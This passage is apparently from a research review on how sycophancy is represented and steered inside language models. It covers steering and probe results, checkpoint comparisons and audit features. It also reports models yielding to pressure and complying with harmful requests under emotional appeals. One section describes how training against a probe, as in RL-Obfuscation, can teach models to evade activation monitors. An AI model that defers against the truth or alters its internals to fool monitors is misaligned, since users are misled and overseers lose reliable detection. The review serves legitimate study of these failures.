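The best probes thus gave some of the weakest steering. The result for attention heads is convincing only in Llama. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which would mean that steering reduced the abandoned answers from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84 in Llama, but only from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90 in Gemma. Even in Llama, random directions lowered the rate of abandoned answers by nine percentage points, about a third of the effect. The advantage also shrank on questions from MMLU and ARC, where steering the heads lowered the rate by 0.9 to 7.6 points.

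Steering the heads did not noticeably reduce self-correction. Subtracting the correct answers that survived pushback from all correct second answers in the same figures gives the number of wrong answers each model corrected. With steering, this rose from 19 of 78 to 29 of 74 in Gemma and went from 20 of 79 to 18 of 80 in Llama. Most of Gemma's gain in accuracy after pushback came from these corrections. The numbers are small, but the result contrasts with *Room to Reconsider*, which reports that a sycophancy direction can suppress self-correction, to an extent that depends on the allowed reply length.

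Some of the steered replies were still polite. Asked whether *T. rex* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans, Gemma originally apologised and changed its correct answer. After steering, it still apologised and told the user they were right to question it, then repeated the correct answer. The apology no longer made sense, but the example suggests that a model can lose the tendency to yield and keep the polite phrases that usually go with it.

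### A search for the direction before the reply

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found almost no sign of a model's decision to yield at the last token before the second reply, although probes that are 99.6% accurate suggest that the decision is easy to detect in the residual stream. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and challenged each answer in four ways: with simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, and a report that other people disagreed. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, respectively.

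The researchers subtracted the average activation when a model kept its answer from the average when it switched, comparing only responses to the same question, and then averaged these differences over questions. Before testing the resulting direction, they set up four safeguards:

- They left out all the conversations about one question at a time, computed the direction from the rest, and scored the omitted ones.
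- They repeated the procedure 20 times with shuffled labels.
- They ran it on a difference known to exist, between prompts with and without pushback.
- They required an AUROC of at least 0.70, and a score more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average, before any causal experiment.

An early trial shows why this was necessary. With 52 conversations and 1,536 dimensions, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to compute it but 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation, so it had mostly fitted its own data.

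With the full data, the best layer scored 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama, compared with 1.000 in both models for detecting pushback. Qwen's score barely exceeded the shuffled threshold of 0.574, and Llama's fell below its threshold of 0.581. Qwen's small margin may come from choosing the best of 28 layers. The shuffled scores averaged 0.504, close to chance, which suggests they were not selected the same way.

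The perfect score on the positive control does not show that the method would find a subtle difference. Prompts with pushback contain an extra message, so they differ from the other prompts in length and format, and the network's first layers could encode this obvious difference.

When each probe read the activations could explain much of the gap between the two studies. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* gives an example of a sycophantic reply that begins with "You are absolutely correct to question me!", and a probe that read the activations after those words would only need to detect an apology. Aamir and Bin Adil's probe read them before the model had written anything. Their models were also smaller, so a direct comparison would need both readings from the same model.

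### Borrowed roles

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested whether reducing sycophancy requires a direction built for that purpose. They took vectors for general roles from an existing library, where each vector is the difference between a model's activations in the role and its activations as its usual assistant. They compared the vectors for three critical roles (Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate) with a CAA vector extracted from about 2,000 labelled pairs. On 300 philosophical questions where the user had stated an opinion, they measured the log-odds of agreeing, log p(agreeing answer) − log p(other answer).

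The critical roles achieved 68% of CAA's average reduction in the log-odds of agreeing in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. When measured by the share of agreeing answers, however, the roles compared better with CAA in Gemma than in Qwen. They lowered that share by an average of 9.2 points in Gemma, where CAA lowered it by 8.9, and by 13.0 points in Qwen, where CAA lowered it by 20.9. Qwen's log-odds averaged 3 before steering, so an intervention could weaken its preference for agreeing on many questions without changing the answer. The Judge vector, for example, lowered the log-odds by 1.70 but the share of agreeing answers by only 4.4 points.

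Random vectors of the same size hardly affected Gemma. In Qwen, they lowered the log-odds by 1.10 on average at the strength used for CAA, more than half of CAA's effect of 1.97. But they changed far fewer answers than CAA did, lowering agreement by 5.3 points compared with 20.9.

Two-option tests also have to separate agreement from a preference for a letter. Unsteered Gemma chose option A 93% of the time, so Kelkar and colleagues presented each question with the options in both orders. Yang and colleagues used a similar control. They measured how far steering shifted the model towards A or B, and then the shift towards agreement that remained when the letter effects cancelled. If steering only added one unit to the log-odds of A, the log-odds of the agreeing option would rise by one when A was that option and fall by one when B was, so the average change would be zero.

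Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims to see whether the vectors made it contradict everyone. It gave the correct fact in all 16 cases without steering, and also with the Skeptic, Judge or CAA vector. With the Devil's Advocate vector, 13 replies were correct and three were unclear. Aamir and Bin Adil cite this study as evidence that the model stays accurate when the user is right, but it tested only eight true claims. A model that went wrong on 31% of true claims would still have a 5% chance of getting all eight right, so the test could easily miss a loss as large as the one Buchan found.

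The scoring is also lenient for this purpose, because an AI reviewer checked whether the correct fact was visible in the reply, not whether the model agreed with the user. A reply that began "I must respectfully disagree" and then restated the user's true claim would count as correct. An earlier count based on keywords was too strict. It found only 9 correct replies for CAA and 13 for Skeptic, but the role's apparent advantage disappeared when the reviewer read for meaning.

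### Accepting valid corrections

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested how often four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gave way to pressure and how often they accepted valid corrections. When a model's first answer was correct, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note that supported the correct answer. On average, the models gave way to pressure between 17% (Qwen3-8B) and 74% (Llama-3.2-3B) of the time, and they accepted the note between 54% and 64% of the time. All four models corrected themselves less often when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

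Training the models to withstand pressure often made them worse at using evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced yielding on a fact-checking dataset by 33 points but also reduced corrections by about 50 points. But on questions about lesser-known people and things, the same kind of training reduced yielding by 42 points and increased corrections by about 10 points.

Ma and colleagues looked for its cause in two steering directions:

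v_yielding = mean [h(pressure) − h(no feedback)]

v_updating = mean [h(evidence) − h(no feedback)]

The cosine between them was about 0.6, which the researchers interpret as a shared mechanism for yielding and updating. However, both subtractions compare a conversation that has a second message with one that doesn't. Suppose each direction is the sum of a common part c, which represents the extra message, and a part of its own with length p, all at right angles. The cosine would then be

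|c|² / (|c|² + p²)

This equals 0.6 when |c|² is 1.5 times p², even if deference and learning from evidence have nothing in common. That possibility is worth taking seriously because Aamir and Bin Adil could detect pushback perfectly and found similar directions for all four styles of it. The averages also include questions on which the model did not change its answer, so v_yielding captures the effect of pushback more than it captures yielding.

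The individual components provide slightly better evidence. On TruthfulQA, the behaviours shared 26 to 35 of the 50 attention heads with the largest estimated influence on each. Some of this overlap could also appear in the same comparison without feedback, but the overlap is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that heads involved in persuasion also carry justified changes of answer.

Removing the shared part from each direction should make steering more selective. Ma and colleagues called a setting selective if yielding did not rise and corrections increased for both presentations of the note. The number of selective settings rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. If steering moved the three rates up or down at random, an average of 4.5 settings would qualify, or 9 if the two correction rates always moved together. The increase is therefore weak evidence that removing the shared part helps.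 In the best result for Llama-3.1-8B, yielding fell by 9.4 points, and corrections rose by 4.5 points for the plain note and 1.5 for the user's version.

### Refusing harmful requests

The same tendency to agree with users might lead a model to accept false claims and to comply with harmful requests. If so, reducing sycophancy should strengthen refusals. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested this on three Qwen3.5 base models using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers had each model write a sycophantic and an independent answer to the same 1,400 requests, then chose the feature with the largest average difference between the two.

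Subtracting the feature during generation turned 109 of the 2B model's 190 sycophantic replies into objective ones. Adding it turned 128 of 146 independent replies into sycophantic ones. "Sycophantic" here means excessively flattering or validating, which is broader than agreeing with false claims. Some requests were harmful, and the sycophantic answer to those was to comply, so the feature already had some connection with refusal.

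For the refusal tests, Wang, Zou and Wu changed the training instead. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic replies mixed with 1,000 ordinary instructions, while adding the feature's direction with strength β. They removed it before testing. Adding the direction during training should have the opposite effect to adding it during generation, because the weights then have less to learn. Suppose a is the sycophantic push that the weights supply, a₀ its starting value and a† the value that fits the training replies. Training minimises

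(w/2)(a + β − a†)² + (ρ/2)(a − a₀)²

where w is the importance of fitting the replies and ρ the resistance to change. The solution is lower than it would be without the added direction by wβ/(w + ρ). If w and ρ are equal, the weights end up with a push that is smaller by half of β.

At β = 5, the largest model gave 131 sycophantic replies out of 400, compared with 345 after ordinary fine-tuning. Its refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, rising from 237 to 242 out of 296. In the 2B model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusals fell by 7. Directions for random features sometimes improved refusals as much or more. Reducing flattery and validation therefore did not reliably make the models safer.

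The researchers then added two or three sentences of emotional pressure to each harmful request, such as an appeal to trust the user and not refuse. For this test they used stronger injections, with β between 10 and 80. The table gives the share of requests each model refused.

| Model | Pressure added | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary sycophantic fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the feature added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
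| 2B | No | 42% | 42% | 76% |
| 2B | Yes | 65% | 57% | 75% |
| 9B | No | 87% | 78% | 77% |
| 9B | Yes | 91% | 66% | 80% |
| 35B-A3B | No | 89% | 80% | 86% |
| 35B-A3B | Yes | 92% | 64% | 91% |

In the two larger models, sycophantic training weakened refusals mainly when the user applied pressure, and adding the feature reversed much of the loss. This suggests that deference and refusal interact when the user makes an emotional appeal, even if they are largely separate otherwise. But all three original models refused more often with the pressure than without it, perhaps because telling a model not to refuse is a sign that the request is harmful. In the 2B model, refusals without pressure fell by 7 points at β = 5 but rose by 34 at β = 10, so the side effect of a direction can reverse as its strength increases.

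### Which side effects the studies measured

The next table collects the main results. A dash means the study reports no measurement for that intervention. The correction rates for *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* are calculated from its published accuracies. The reductions for Kelkar and colleagues are averages over the three critical roles.

| Study and model | Intervention | Sycophancy | Agreement with true claims | Correction of wrong answers | Refusal of harmful requests | Accuracy without pressure |
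|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues, Llama 2 13B | CAA vector subtracted | Probability of sycophantic option: 0.63 to 0.56 | – | – | – | MMLU: 0.63 to 0.58 |
| *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Gemma 3 4B | Probe directions in heads | 41% to 34% | – | 24% to 39% | – | 52% to 55% |
| *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Llama 3.2 3B | Probe directions in heads | 52% to 25% | – | 25% to 23% | – | 52% to 51% |
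| Kelkar and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B | Critical role vectors added | Down 9 points | – | – | – | – |
| Kelkar and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B | Critical role vectors added | Down 13 points | Correct fact given for 8 of 8 (Skeptic, Judge), as before | – | – | – |
| Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Separated directions in heads (best setting) | Down 9 points | – | Up 4.5 points | – | – |
| Wang, Zou and Wu, Qwen3.5-2B | Feature subtracted during generation | 57% of sycophantic replies became objective | – | – | – | – |
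| Wang, Zou and Wu, Qwen3.5-2B | Feature added during fine-tuning (β = 5) | Down 43 points | – | – | Down 7 points | – |
| Wang, Zou and Wu, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Feature added during fine-tuning (β = 5) | 86% to 33% | – | – | 80% to 82% | – |
| Aamir and Bin Adil, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B | No steering, because the direction failed validation | – | – | – | – | – |

None of these studies reports a measure of warmth or instruction-following, and no row in the table covers more than two of the wanted behaviours. The empty cells matter because side effects are hard to predict from the directions alone. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. Steering one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering the second weakened the first. Similarity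 between directions explained at most 23% of these effects. A small cosine between a sycophancy direction and a warmth direction would therefore be poor evidence that steering sycophancy leaves warmth intact.

### What success and failure can prove

Successful steering shows that a model's answer is sensitive to a direction, but not that the model normally uses that direction when it defers. For a small push, the change in the log-odds of agreeing is approximately

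Δ ≈ α g · d

where d is the steering direction and g, the gradient, shows how sensitive the log-odds are to each dimension of the activations. Any d that is not at right angles to g will have some effect, including most random vectors. This may be why random vectors reduced agreement in Qwen, although steering at that strength can also have effects that the approximation leaves out.

Directions that look unrelated can also work through the same sensitivity. Kelkar and colleagues found that the role vectors in Qwen had cosines of about 0.11 or less, in absolute value, with the CAA vector. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.33 with g and nothing else in common, the cosine between them is 0.33², or about 0.11. The low similarity is therefore compatible with either a shared route to the answer or two separate mechanisms.

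Researchers also choose interventions by how well they work. Shapira and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting activations for neutral prompts from activations for prompts with a user's wrong suggestion. They then used results on a development set to choose the layer, the strength, and whether to add or subtract the direction. This is a sensible way to find an effective intervention, but it selects for influence on the answer, regardless of what the direction represents.

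*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* reports that steering reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations tested. The rates ended in a fairly narrow band wherever they had started, so the largest reductions occurred where sycophancy had been highest. The paper attributes this to suppressed deference to authority, but a model that had become less responsive to its prompt in general could show the same pattern.

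Showing that a model uses a direction requires evidence from its ordinary runs. Activations along the direction should differ between runs where the model gives in to the user and runs where it does not, and removing only that difference should change the answer. Chen and colleagues' experiments with opinion heads come closer to this standard because they replaced the heads' activations with those from a neutral run instead of adding a vector of arbitrary size.

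Failed steering is equally ambiguous, because a good probe can be a poor steering direction. Suppose one dimension of the activations contains a deference signal plus unrelated variation, x₁ = s + n, and another contains only the unrelated variation, x₂ = n. A probe can recover the signal perfectly by computing x₁ − x₂. A change in deference would move only x₁, but steering along the probe's direction also moves x₂ and disrupts whatever the network uses x₂ for. Something like this could explain why the most accurate probes in Gemma's residual stream barely affected its behaviour.

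Aamir and Bin Adil's models always chose the most probable next word, so the same prompt always led to the same reply. The activations across the whole prompt must therefore have determined whether the model would yield. The researchers looked for a single linear direction at one token, using a few hundred conversations, and did not find one. The information could still lie at earlier tokens, in particular attention heads, or in a combination that no single direction captures.

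Aamir and Bin Adil's plan required a readable direction before any steering experiment, so it ruled out steering once the direction had failed. That requirement is reasonable for claiming that the model uses the direction. It is too strict for predicting whether steering would change the model's behaviour, since Kelkar and colleagues' role vectors reduced agreement even though they were not chosen for their ability to detect it.

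## Comparing models before and after training

Steering can show which activations influence a reply, but not where the tendency to defer came from. Training might have created a new mechanism or extended a disposition the model already had, such as helpfulness or attention to the person it addresses. Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at successive stages of training, can help tell these possibilities apart. Pretraining produces a base model. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good replies, followed by preference training on pairs of replies ranked by people or other models.

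Many researchers attribute sycophancy to preference data, partly because Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs. If preference data were the whole explanation, base models should rarely defer to users, and sycophancy should rise mainly during preference training.

### What base models already do

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, compared base and chat models from four families. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a form of preference training.) They used only questions to which both versions gave the correct answer with a probability above 80%. Most of the pressure came from three other language models arguing for the same wrong answer, rather than from a user. The base models gave in at least as often as the chat models in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the prompt presented the arguments as the model's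 own earlier turns, the base version of Qwen gave in 92% of the time and the chat version 38%.

This kind of failure therefore doesn't require preference training, which may even reduce it. But a base model that repeats an answer three speakers agree on may simply be predicting text well. The prompt ended with "The correct answer is (", and in most documents those words would introduce the speakers' conclusion. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, replacing one of the three speakers with a dissenter who argued for the correct answer cut the rate from 76% to 5%. A dissenter who stated the correct answer without arguing for it had 80% to 90% of that effect. The model was responding mainly to which answers the text endorsed and how unanimously.

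Using activation patching, Kumarappan and Mujoo traced the change of answer in this model to attention in layers 14 to 18, roughly where Chen and colleagues found that a user's opinion redirects answer retrieval. Kumarappan and Mujoo then took the 100 sparse-autoencoder features that pressure had changed most and reset them to their values without pressure. The probability of the promoted answer fell by 22 percentage points. Resetting only the features that pressure had weakened lowered it by 16 points, while resetting only those it had strengthened had almost no effect. They conclude that pressure suppresses ordinary reasoning rather than activating a sycophancy circuit. However, the reset did little to restore the correct answer, which gained only 3.5 points. The rest of the probability went to the other wrong options.

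### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Yang and colleagues tested the common view on three models whose developers publish checkpoints and most of the training data. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer and how often it sided with a user's opinion on philosophy, politics or language research. They also measured how often its personal advice validated users, accepted their framing or avoided direct guidance.

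| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
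| Sycophancy in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised only four of the nine scores, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise after SFT was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on opinions, and it came from a final training stage that rewards answers a program can check. SFT can also undo earlier gains. An intermediate SmolLM3 checkpoint abandoned only 24.5% of its correct answers, but the rate had more than doubled by the end of SFT.

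Yang and colleagues emphasise that every SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% of what the model scored after preference training. That percentage includes whatever score the base model already had. On opinions, Tülu 3's score rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and 7.2 of those points, more than a third, came from preference training.

The prompt may also partly explain the high rates for base models in the first test. Base models do not use a chat format, so after the user's objection their prompt continued with "Revised Answer:", which suggests that the answer should change. *No Matter Who You Are* reports the opposite pattern, with higher rates in chat models, for pushback that names no alternative. The rate of abandoned answers was 58% in the base version of Gemma-2-9B and 75% in the chat version. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 2% and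 76%. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the user always named another answer. A base model can copy an answer from the text, but a model may need training on dialogue before it treats doubt alone as a reason to change. This would fit the evidence from Chen and colleagues that the two kinds of pressure work through partly different heads.

### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which training data strengthen sycophancy. They used the CAA calculation to build a direction from 450 opinion questions, with A as the agreeing answer on exactly half of them. They did this only for the base and final checkpoints, although they scored behaviour at every stage.

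Their checks on the direction gave mixed results. In the final SmolLM3 model, the average probability of the agreeing option fell from 83% to 57% when they subtracted the direction, but it also fell, to 65%, when they added it. They traced this to a push towards the word "Agree", which contradicts a user who disagrees with the statement. On 20 open-ended prompts that all sought agreement, adding the direction raised a judge's sycophancy score from 23 to 50 out of 100 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 in OLMo 3. Random directions of the same size raised SmolLM3's score by 4 points on average. The direction can make two of the models more agreeable, but it comes from matters of opinion, so it may have little to do with accepting a falsehood.

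To score a training example x, they averaged the activations over its text and projected the result onto the direction v:

s(x) = (h̄(x) − μ) · v

Here μ is the average over all the scored training data, so a positive score means that the example lies further along the direction than average. SFT and preference data had the same average score in SmolLM3 (0.025). Preference data scored higher in OLMo 3 (0.066 against 0.052) and lower in Tülu 3 (0.001 against 0.014). But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that SFT provides the greatest exposure to sycophancy.

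The content of those datasets makes this doubtful. The top one for both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consists of school mathematics problems about named people. In a similar example, Mr. Johnson takes his three children to the pool, and the reply starts calculating what he will spend. These problems contain no opinion to agree with, so the score must reflect something else, perhaps an obliging tone. For Tülu 3, the ranking of datasets also depended heavily on whether the direction came from the base or the final checkpoint, and the rank correlation between the two was only 0.18.

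Average scores are also a poor guide to what preference training teaches, because the training depends on the difference between the two replies in a pair. In all three models, the preferred replies scored 0.020 to 0.025 higher than the rejected ones. Preference data could therefore push a model towards agreement even if the average score of its replies were zero. The pattern was weaker for human preferences on Reddit, where the reply that readers preferred scored higher in only 52% to 53% of pairs.

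### How preference training can amplify agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how preference training can strengthen a tendency without creating it. They analyse an idealised version in which training raises the probability of replies that score well on a reward model, a network that predicts which reply people would prefer, while keeping the model close to its starting point. For a user's false claim, their result implies

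new odds of agreeing = old odds × (m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over replies that agree and m₀ the average over replies that correct the user. The reward is r, and β is the strength of the optimisation. If the ratio is 3, a model that agreed 10% of the time will agree 25% of the time, but one that agreed 0.1% of the time will still agree only 0.3% of the time. A model that almost never defers before preference training has little for the reward to amplify.

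To measure whether reward models favor agreement over correction, researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. A checkpoint after preference training was also more sycophantic overall than the one before it.

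This fits the mixed results of Yang and colleagues better than either side's simple claim does. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so the net effect depends on the mix of questions and on how often the model already agreed. Preference data can also reduce sycophancy, as it did in Pandey's experiment, where the pairs rewarded contradicting mistaken users. Preference data is one possible amplifier of sycophancy, but the checkpoints show that much of the behaviour can develop without it.

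This does not rule out human preferences as a cause, however. Developers generated much of the SFT data for these three models with larger models that had already undergone preference training. A small model could therefore pick up the effects of human preferences by imitating the larger models' replies, before its own preference training begins.

### Recognising an addressee

*No Matter Who You Are* examines addressivity, a disposition that training might extend. The literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin used the term for the quality of language that is directed towards someone. A base model continues a document, whereas a chat model replies to a person. The researchers hypothesised that recognising an addressee leads to sycophancy once training also rewards the model for satisfying that addressee.

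The researchers looked for features that respond to three cues: the chat template that marks the user's turn, an instruction to respond to the user instead of continuing the text, and first-person instead of third-person wording. For each cue, they compared prompts with the same content, with and without the cue, and picked the sparse-autoencoder feature whose activation the cue raised most and the one whose activation it lowered most. As a check, they altered the weights so that the model could no longer write along a given feature's direction. In most cases, this made the model worse at working out who the next speaker was addressing in a conversation among several people. Base and chat models had been about equally good at this task, so post-training did not have to create the ability.

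Steering with these features changed sycophancy much more consistently after post-training than before. In the chat versions, it moved sycophancy significantly in the intended direction in 58 of 60 comparisons for Gemma-2-9B and 54 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the base versions, it did so in none of 32 for Gemma and four of 32 for Llama. Random features had no such effect. The changes were larger for social sycophancy than for sycophancy about facts. In Gemma, adding the feature for the instruction cue raised validation of users in moral dilemmas by 31 points and the rate of abandoned answers by 10. Adding its counterpart, the feature most closely tied to instructions to continue the text, lowered these rates by 9 and 2 points.

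Because those features came from different versions of the models, the researchers also took one feature from each base model and used it in both the base and chat versions. The Gemma feature raised the rate of agreement with a user's wrong answer by 36 percentage points in the chat version and 3 in the base version. The Llama feature hardly changed the answers, but it shifted the balance between yes and no by 1.8 logits in the chat version and barely shifted it in the base version. Post-training seems to have strengthened the connection between an existing signal and agreement.

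The evidence for the internal connection is less consistent, and the link is least clear on factual questions, where the model most plausibly encodes the correct answer. If addressivity drives sycophancy, ablating the addressivity feature should weaken the activation of a feature for sycophancy. On moral dilemmas it did, by 74% in the chat version of Gemma and 9% in the base version. On factual questions, ablation strengthened the activation instead, by 11% in the chat version and nearly 200% in the base version.

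Adding the counterpart features did not meaningfully reduce instruction-following or conversational quality. But the study did not test whether the steered models still agreed with users who were right. Making a model less responsive to users might also make it less responsive to valid corrections.

To test whether the deference is tied to a particular addressee, researchers trained two Gemma base models with "John" in place of "user" as the label for the other speaker. The models were about as sycophantic towards other names as towards John. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone raised the rate of abandoned answers from 2% to 63% in the 2-billion-parameter model, and further preference training lowered it to 56%. In the 9-billion-parameter model, SFT barely changed that rate (58% to 59%) but increased validation in moral dilemmas by 40 points. SFT can therefore produce strong deference without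 preference training, but its effect depends on the model and the kind of sycophancy.

### Training against an internal signal

If an internal signal marks sycophancy, developers could penalise it during training. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, gave an early demonstration. They trained a probe on a reward model's activations to recognise sycophantic replies, and subtracted its score S from the reward R:

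R̂ = R − λS

They chose λ so that S varied three quarters as much as the reward. A language model then wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the system kept the comment with the highest score. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on whether the user liked the poem with the original reward, but less with the penalty.

Their test used feedback on poems, which has no right answer, and selected among a model's replies without retraining the model. It also does not show whether the penalty would discourage genuine agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive a correction that applies a similar penalty only when the user's belief is false. Developers can apply it to questions that have an answer key, but on other prompts they would first need to know whether the user is right.

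Retraining a model against a probe on its own activations creates another risk, because the model can lower the probe's score without changing its behaviour. Let w be the probe's direction and g the gradient of the answer with respect to the activations, as in the earlier approximation for steering. The part of w at right angles to g is

u = w − (w · g / |g|²) g

Moving the activations against u lowers the probe's score but, to a first approximation, doesn't change the model's answer. The share of w's squared length that lies in u is 1 − cos²(w, g), which is 91% if the cosine is 0.3. When a probe matches what the model uses less closely, training has more room to lower the probe's score without changing the answer.

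*RL-Obfuscation* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning can teach language models to alter their activations and evade probes, even when the training has no access to the probes' gradients. The models had less success against monitors that combined activations from all the generated tokens. The experiments did not cover ambiguous behaviour such as lying, so they establish the risk in general but not for sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman avoided the problem of altered activations because their probe read a separate, fixed reward model. A language model trained against such a reward could still learn wording that the probe misses. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia warn that optimising against any imperfect detector of agreement may exploit its errors.

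A model can also be trained on its activations without a probe. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares two ways of training a model to respond the same way with and without an irrelevant cue. One trains the model's outputs to match, and the other trains its activations to match. Training on outputs protected better against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), while training on activations barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests. The researchers write that their intuition about how well training on internals would work was wrong.

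### Acceptance of corrections carried too far

If sycophancy is a useful trait that training extends too far, the same training should make a model more likely to change its answer both when it should and when it shouldn't. The medical questions used by Yang and colleagues allow a rough test, because the user sometimes corrected the model's mistake and sometimes suggested a wrong answer when the model was right.

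| Model | Correct answers abandoned (base to final) | Wrong answers corrected (base to final) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 66% to 80% | 66% to 86% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 84% to 82% | 63% to 80% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 61% to 72% | 61% to 85% |

The base models of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 gave in equally often whether the user was right or wrong, as they would if they merely copied the answer in the prompt. Training made them more willing to change their answers in both cases, but more so when the user was right. This is what we would expect if training taught them to accept corrections but not to tell reliably which ones were right. In mathematics, however, Tülu 3 abandoned 55% of its correct answers before training and 25% after, while the share of wrong answers it corrected fell only from 67% to 62%. So training can make a model more selective when it can check an answer for itself. The size of all these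 changes is uncertain because the base models were given an unusual prompt.

Imitation could also explain the joint rise on medical questions. A model that learned from agreeable replies would accept both good and bad corrections more often, even if training had not overextended an existing trait. The idea of an overextended trait differs in that the same components would serve both behaviours. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found such an overlap in the weights of finished models, but measuring it at every checkpoint would be a better test. If the shared weights already support sound updating in the base model and SFT then increases their influence on sycophantic agreement, training has probably overextended an existing ability. If they don't support sound updating until SFT, the model more likely learned both behaviours together from the replies it imitated.

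## Telling excessive deference from wanted deference in an audit

An auditor who checks a model's activations for signs of danger might look for features related to deception, manipulation or hostility. A model that agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia may show none of these. Its active features may relate to helpfulness, agreement and attention to the user, and they may be just as active when the model rightly accepts a correction. A list of active features may therefore not show whether the deference is excessive, which the auditor still has to judge.

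### Features that look harmless

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) described early examples of such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones. They extracted millions of features with sparse autoencoders and listed three as related to sycophancy: empathy of the "yeah, me too" kind, sycophantic praise, and sarcastic praise. The empathy feature responds to ordinary rapport, in which one speaker shares another's experience, such as being an orphan. The sycophantic-praise feature responds to characters flattering an emperor, so it would probably also respond if a user asked for a scene at a royal court.

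*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested the sycophantic-praise feature with a prompt in which a user claims to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The model normally replied that the saying was old and well known. When the feature was fixed at five times its maximum activation, the model called the user an "unmatched genius" and accepted the saying as new. The feature can cause flattery and, at this strength, acceptance of a false claim. But the unaltered model had corrected the user, so the experiment doesn't show what causes sycophancy in ordinary use. The paper also warns against inferring goals from active features. A feature for dangerous AI, for example, might be active because the model is explaining that it is harmless.

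In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B more systematically. They had a model rewrite each neutral reply in three steps of increasing sycophancy and three of decreasing sycophancy. They then kept the features whose average activation never fell from one step to the next in either direction. Their automatic labels included formal honorific greetings, submissive actions in role-play, and list markers in German and Russian. An auditor searching the labels for signs of danger would probably have passed over all three. The researchers considered some of the automatic labels inadequate and generated new ones.

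### The argument from shared signals

These examples suggest an argument against looking for a sycophancy feature at all:

1. The same internal signals serve excessive deference and wanted deference.
2. Context makes the difference: what the user claimed, what they asked for, and what is true.
3. So no single feature marks the fault.

The evidence only partly supports the claim about shared signals. Shapira and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both found some overlap between the components behind deference and those behind justified changes of answer, but Ying and colleagues could still use a probe to distinguish giving in to an expert from sincere agreement. These findings are compatible because two replies can depend on many of the same components but have different overall patterns of activation.

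The claim about context is true, but it covers two situations. In the first, the relevant context is in the conversation, and the network processes it before replying, so the activations could represent it. In the second, the context is missing. For example, if a user describes a quarrel with their sister and leaves out her side, no reading of the activations can recover what she would have said.

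Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. A network could combine signals it also uses for good answers into a feature that is active only when the network agrees with a claim it represents as false. In the two-signal model, a single direction separates sycophantic agreement from the other three kinds of reply.

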